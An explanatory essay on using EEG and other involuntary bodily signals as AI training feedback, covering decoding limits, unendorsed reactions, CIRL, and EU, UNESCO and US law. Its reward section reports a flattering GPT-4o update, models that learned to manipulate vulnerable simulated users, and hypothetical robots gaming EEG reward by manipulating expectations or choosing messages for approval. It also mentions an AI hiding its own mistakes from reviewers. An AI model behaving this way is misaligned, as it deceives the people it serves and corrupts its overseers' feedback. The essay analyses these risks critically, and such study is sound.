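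In *Phase Lock*, Pugnet (2026) argues that keyboards, screens and clicks are too narrow a channel for steering capable AI, and that controlling AI from outside will work for only a few more years. Pugnet proposes using brain-computer interfaces to supply a training signal from which AI could learn people's intentions and values directly. However, this learning would not be fully direct, because inferring a value from a recording would still require a decoder and a bridge assumption.

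### What the signals offer

Compared with ratings, brain signals are fast, frequent, effortless and hard to fake. How much that is worth depends on the alternative.

Suppose the robot makes a move every two seconds and 5 per cent of its moves are errors. With the 75 per cent decoder described earlier, each reading provides about 0.04 bits of information, or roughly 1.1 bits a minute if the decoder's errors are independent. An honest yes or no to whether a move was correct provides 0.29 bits, since the answer is nearly always yes. The woman would have to answer about four questions a minute to match the cap, which few people would put up with for long.

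The cap compares less well with a stop button. She has to watch the arm for the cap to work, and while watching she could press a button just for the errors, once or twice a minute. If she catches every error and the developers treat no press as approval, the button gives them about 8.6 bits a minute, over seven times as much as the cap. EEG is therefore most useful when pressing a button is difficult or too slow, for example because her hands are full or she is paralysed.

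Because brain and body signals are hard to fake, they could also help identify careless ratings. A paid rater can click through hundreds of comparisons without reading them, and the clicks will look normal. A recording of gaze or brain activity might show that the rater wasn't paying attention. Developers could then discard those ratings without treating the signal as a measure of what the rater wants.

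### Mistakes that nobody is watching

An error-related potential (ErrP) appears only if the person notices the error, and decoding it requires knowing roughly when that happened. Both conditions hold when a robot arm moves towards the wrong object, but not for much of the work people now give to AI. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) describes AI agents that can read instructions, use tools, revise their plans and keep going until they judge a long task complete, often with nobody following each step.

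Suppose the robot tidies the kitchen in 5,000 steps while the woman is out, and she comes home to find her best glasses under a stack of pans. Even a perfect error signal at that moment provides at most 1 bit, but identifying one bad step among 5,000 equally likely ones takes log₂ 5,000, or about 12.3 bits. If she told the robot that the glasses shouldn't be under the pans, it could find the step in its own records.

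Developers could show her a recording of the work. At two seconds a step, all 5,000 steps would take 2 hours and 47 minutes to watch, while a selection of 100 would take just over three minutes. If 50 of the 5,000 steps were bad, a random selection of 100 would include at least one of them about 64 per cent of the time. If only one step were bad, the selection would include it 2 per cent of the time. A program could pick out the most suspicious steps instead, but it should not be the AI under review, which could leave out its own mistakes and take advantage of the evaluator seeing only part of the work.

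Some mistakes also have no clear moment of discovery. A person reading code may take several minutes to realise that a line is wrong, and may first react to a later line that doesn't fit with it. An eye tracker could show only which line the person was reading at each moment, not which line had caused the doubt.

Failures to act are even harder to detect. Ferreira imagines a personal assistant that detects, at almost the same time, an urgent warning from its user's workplace, several messages from relatives about a school event, and signs that the user has been sitting still for hours. The assistant has to decide what to raise now, what to leave for later and what not to mention. If it wrongly withholds the warning, the user's brain has nothing to react to at that moment.

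Brain signals could be most useful for detecting unwelcome interruptions, as in the same example. An interruption has a clear start, the user notices it at once, and only the user knows how unwelcome it was. Asking the user would mean interrupting again. A decoder could help the assistant learn when to stay quiet, but the assistant would also need other feedback to learn which messages it should have delivered.

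A network that predicts brain responses, like the one Zhuang and colleagues trained for cars, could be used when no person is watching. But it would have learned only from events that people noticed while wearing an EEG cap, so it would be least reliable for hidden mistakes, where developers need the most help.

### Reactions that people would not endorse

The woman may feel disgust at an unfamiliar dish and then enjoy it. She may wince when an AI system finds a serious mistake in a report she has just finished, although she would much rather know about it. If developers trained the system to avoid causing such reactions, it would learn not to point out her mistakes.

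She can wait to give a rating until she has tasted the dish or calmed down, and she can change it or refuse to give one. Her brain responds before she can do any of this, and once the EEG cap is on, she cannot withhold or change individual responses.

The philosophical objection is that an AI system may be wrong to aim at satisfying people's reactions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. On this view, even a considered preference is only part of what should guide an AI system, and a reaction that comes before any reasoning is a worse guide. They propose aligning an AI system with standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For example, a robot in a care home should perhaps keep offering a resident the medicine she has agreed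 to take, even if she reacts with disgust every time.

Supporters of using these signals can reply that people don't always think carefully about their ratings either. A tired rater may approve a confident answer without checking it, and a polite rater may hide disappointment that a brain response might reveal. These are good reasons to distrust some ratings, but they don't show that an immediate reaction is a considered judgement.

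A more practical option is to use the signal to decide when to ask the woman. With the same decoder and error rate, 400 moves produce 110 flags, 15 of them for real errors. If the robot asked only about flagged moves, she would answer 110 questions instead of 400, and the robot would miss 5 of the 20 errors. Her answers would then provide the training labels, so collecting them would no longer be effortless for her.

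Developers could also show her the readings afterwards and let her correct or delete them before training. This fits Ferreira's account of a personal assistant, which can never observe its user's condition directly. In that account, the assistant should treat its estimate as uncertain and open to correction, and act under a mandate that the user can revoke. Revoking the mandate would stop the assistant from acting for her, but it would not remove what a model had already learned from her readings.

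### Rewarding an AI for the signal

Training an AI system on people's reactions rewards it for producing those reactions, whether or not they serve people's goals. Developers have already seen this with explicit feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. In 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with the rest.

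Brain signals offer further ways to do this, such as lowering a person's expectations. Suppose the cup is worth 1 to the woman and the bottle 0, discounting is negligible, and she is 90 per cent sure that the robot will bring the cup. When it does, her signed prediction error is +0.1. If the robot first announces that there may be no cups left, and her confidence drops to 10 per cent, the announcement produces an error of −0.8 and the cup then produces an error of +0.9. The total is still +0.1, so the robot gains nothing from the announcement.

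This protection depends on the cap recording both reactions. If the message reaches her phone before she puts the cap on, the robot earns 0.9 instead of 0.1 for the same cup. The robot could also split the bad news into 40 small disappointments of 0.02 each, too faint for most decoders to detect. She would be no better off, and would have spent the morning expecting not to get the cup.

Another way is to search for messages that produce the right response. *Concept2Brain* (2026) predicts EEG responses from images and text. With a good enough predictor, an AI system could test thousands of candidate messages without showing any of them to a person. Suppose one message in 1,000 gets the highest possible approval score for a reason unrelated to its value, such as a pleasing rhythm. Such messages are so rare that they would barely affect the results of ordinary tests of the decoder. But if an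 AI picks the highest-scoring of 5,000 candidates, there is a 99 per cent chance that the candidates include at least one such message.

Body signals have the same weakness. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, people spent longer on the answers they liked. A model rewarded for reading time could therefore learn to write answers that take longer to read.

Every training signal encourages some of this, so it isn't a reason to prefer ratings in all cases. But a person who recognises flattery can rate it low, while their involuntary reaction may still reward it, just as people laugh at a joke they know is meant to distract them.

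The best defence may be to keep one kind of feedback out of training. If developers train on considered ratings and use EEG only for testing, training gives the AI no direct incentive to influence the EEG. If they train on EEG, they can hold back considered ratings as a check. Suppose the decoder classifies 90 of 100 randomly chosen cases as approved, but people approve of only 70 when they have time to think. The standard error of the second figure is about 4.6 percentage points, so a 20-point gap is a clear warning. The check works only if the AI can't influence which cases people examine and people can recognise its mistakes.

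Zander also worries about deliberate misuse of the signal. The podcast episode discusses how social networks could use unconscious brain reactions to manipulate political opinions, and Zander doubts that regulation alone could prevent this.

The pseudonymous writer niplav is sceptical of the whole approach. Replying to the forum question *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, niplav objects that giving an unaligned AI system access to a person's neural state is dangerous, and that nobody has properly defined what "merging" with AI would mean. For a different view, niplav refers readers to Robert Long.

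Niplav also rejects the forum question's premise that alignment is difficult because AI would struggle to understand human values. Niplav thinks the difficulty is aiming an AI system's thinking at any chosen goal at all. If that is right, better information about what people want doesn't solve the main problem, because a system could predict the woman's approval perfectly and still pursue something else. Brain signals could help expose such a system if she saw it misbehave, but Zander's claim that they offer a path to solving the alignment problem would need a further argument.

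### Reactions are not meant to teach

People who want help usually try to make themselves understood. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) accordingly treats the person and the robot as a team with one reward function, which only the person knows. The person has a reason to act in ways that reveal the goal, because the robot can help more once it has learned the goal.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, combine CIRL with the Boltzmann model. Leaving out the robot's own current action, the probability that the person takes action a is proportional to

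exp(βQ(s, b, a; θ)),

where θ is the person's goal and b is the robot's current belief about that goal. An action can now be valuable because of what the robot will learn from it. The robot takes this into account when it updates its belief, and the model looks for a choice rule and an interpretation that fit each other.

For example, suppose the robot is 80 per cent sure that the woman wants the bottle and is about to fetch it. The drink she wants is worth 5 to her and the other is worth nothing. She can push the bottle away, which makes the robot bring the cup instead, but the effort reduces her reward by 1. With β = 1, she does this 98 per cent of the time if she wants the cup and 0.25 per cent of the time if she wants the bottle. Seeing the push raises the robot's probability for the cup from 20 to 99 per cent. A robot using ordinary IRL assumes that she acts as if the robot already knew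 her goal. Pushing the bottle would be wasted effort whichever drink she wanted, so this robot learns nothing from it.

Fisac and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated kitchen, where a person and a robot cook together but only the person knows the recipe. In one case, the robot believes that the person is making salad, but she wants soup. She waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that expects her to teach realises that someone making salad would have added the spinach, whereas a robot using ordinary IRL misses the hint and the meal fails. With four possible recipes, the teams cooked the right one this often:

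| How the robot interprets the person | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| CIRL | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The simulated people followed the model that the CIRL robot assumed, so real people would probably do less well. Even so, the results show how much a robot can gain when people choose actions to reveal their goals.

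An ErrP lacks this advantage. The woman's brain doesn't produce a clearer signal when the robot is confused, and she can't use the signal to explain that the cup is fine but the route is not. A robot that interpreted her reactions as deliberate hints would read too much into them.

Involuntary signals do have some advantages. Deliberate signals need a shared convention. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who presses a blue or a red button to ask for a blue or a red object. The blue button could just as well mean the red object, as long as both sides know it. A decoder needs calibration, but it doesn't need such an agreement. The table also shows that teaching helps very little when the person's choices are very noisy, so someone who can't control her movements well might communicate more through EEG.

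The robot can also find out some of what the woman doesn't volunteer. If it isn't sure whether she dislikes the route or the object, it can try another route to the same object and compare her reactions. It needs more moves this way than if she told it, and she will dislike some of them.

With practice, she might learn to set off the decoder on purpose, perhaps by imagining a mistake whenever she wanted the arm to stop. She could then use the signal to communicate, but she could also fake it, so developers can't count on a signal that is both under her control and hard to fake.

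### What the law allows

Suppose a company in the European Union pays the woman to wear an EEG cap while she watches AI systems work, and trains those systems on her reactions. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, but list EEG, eye tracking and heartbeats as sources. They count surprise, disgust and satisfaction as emotions, and their broad reading of "workplace" includes contractors and volunteers.

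A decoder that labelled her as satisfied or disgusted would therefore probably be illegal in this job. The law is less clear about the label "error seen". Noticing an error is not obviously an emotion, but surprise is on the list, and the Commission warns against avoiding the ban by calling an emotion an attitude.

Whether the ban covers intentions, such as wanting the cup, is also disputed. The Commission says it does, and the Dutch data protection authority agrees. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* calls this unclear, because the article containing the ban mentions only emotions. Whether the ban applies to an ErrP decoder could depend on whether the company describes it as detecting displeasure or as finding out what she wants.

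According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the safety exception covers protecting life and health but not property, and a company may not reuse the data for other purposes. A factory might be allowed to use EEG to stop a robot arm before it hits someone, but not to train a better robot on the same recordings.

The ban doesn't apply at home. A kitchen robot that inferred the woman's emotions from EEG would instead count as high-risk and have to meet transparency requirements. The ban also covers systems that infer emotions, not training as such. If a company collected raw EEG without inferring emotions from it, data protection law would impose the main limits. In June 2026, the EU Council gave final approval to simpler rules that changed parts of the AI Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

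UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers EEG and other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements, heart rate and skin conductance. According to a guide from the Canadian, German and British UNESCO commissions, use at work should be strictly voluntary, and workers should be able to opt out at any time. Employers should not use the data for purposes that workers haven't agreed to, or share it outside the business without their explicit approval. A company would need that approval to sell recordings of its staff to an AI developer. The guide has no separate rule on training AI, and doesn't explain what should happen to a model already trained on a worker's data if the worker opts out.

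According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, the recommendation also asks states to ban the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems and to restrict its use for "nudging". However, the recommendation isn't legally binding.

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. In *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, Antonopoulos notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, which can include collecting, using and sharing neural data. A company that promised to use EEG only to control a game and then trained an AI system on it could face FTC action. But this authority leaves companies free to train on EEG if they are open and fair about it.

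Several states have gone further, most by adding neural data to the sensitive data that their existing privacy laws protect. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, considers this approach insufficient. The laws' definitions affect which AI training data they cover. Colorado's includes neural data only if somebody uses it, or intends to use it, for identification, which could leave out EEG used only to score a robot's moves. California's has no such condition but excludes information inferred from non-neural data, so a preference inferred from mouse movements would not count as neural data. Workplace rules may follow. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* that lawmakers, companies and unions in California were contesting the use of brain data.

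The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, comes closer to addressing training. Its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, considers not just individual recordings but the whole system of devices, models, cloud services and business practices through which companies collect and reuse neural data. The group warns that AI systems could infer hidden mental states and shape people's thinking through continuous feedback, but acknowledges that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed.

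ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) summarises the group's recommendations. They have no legal force, but they include stronger legal protection for neural data and for inferences drawn from it. Protecting the inferences would matter to the woman in the cap, because the company could delete her EEG and still keep the "error seen" labels and the model it trained on them.
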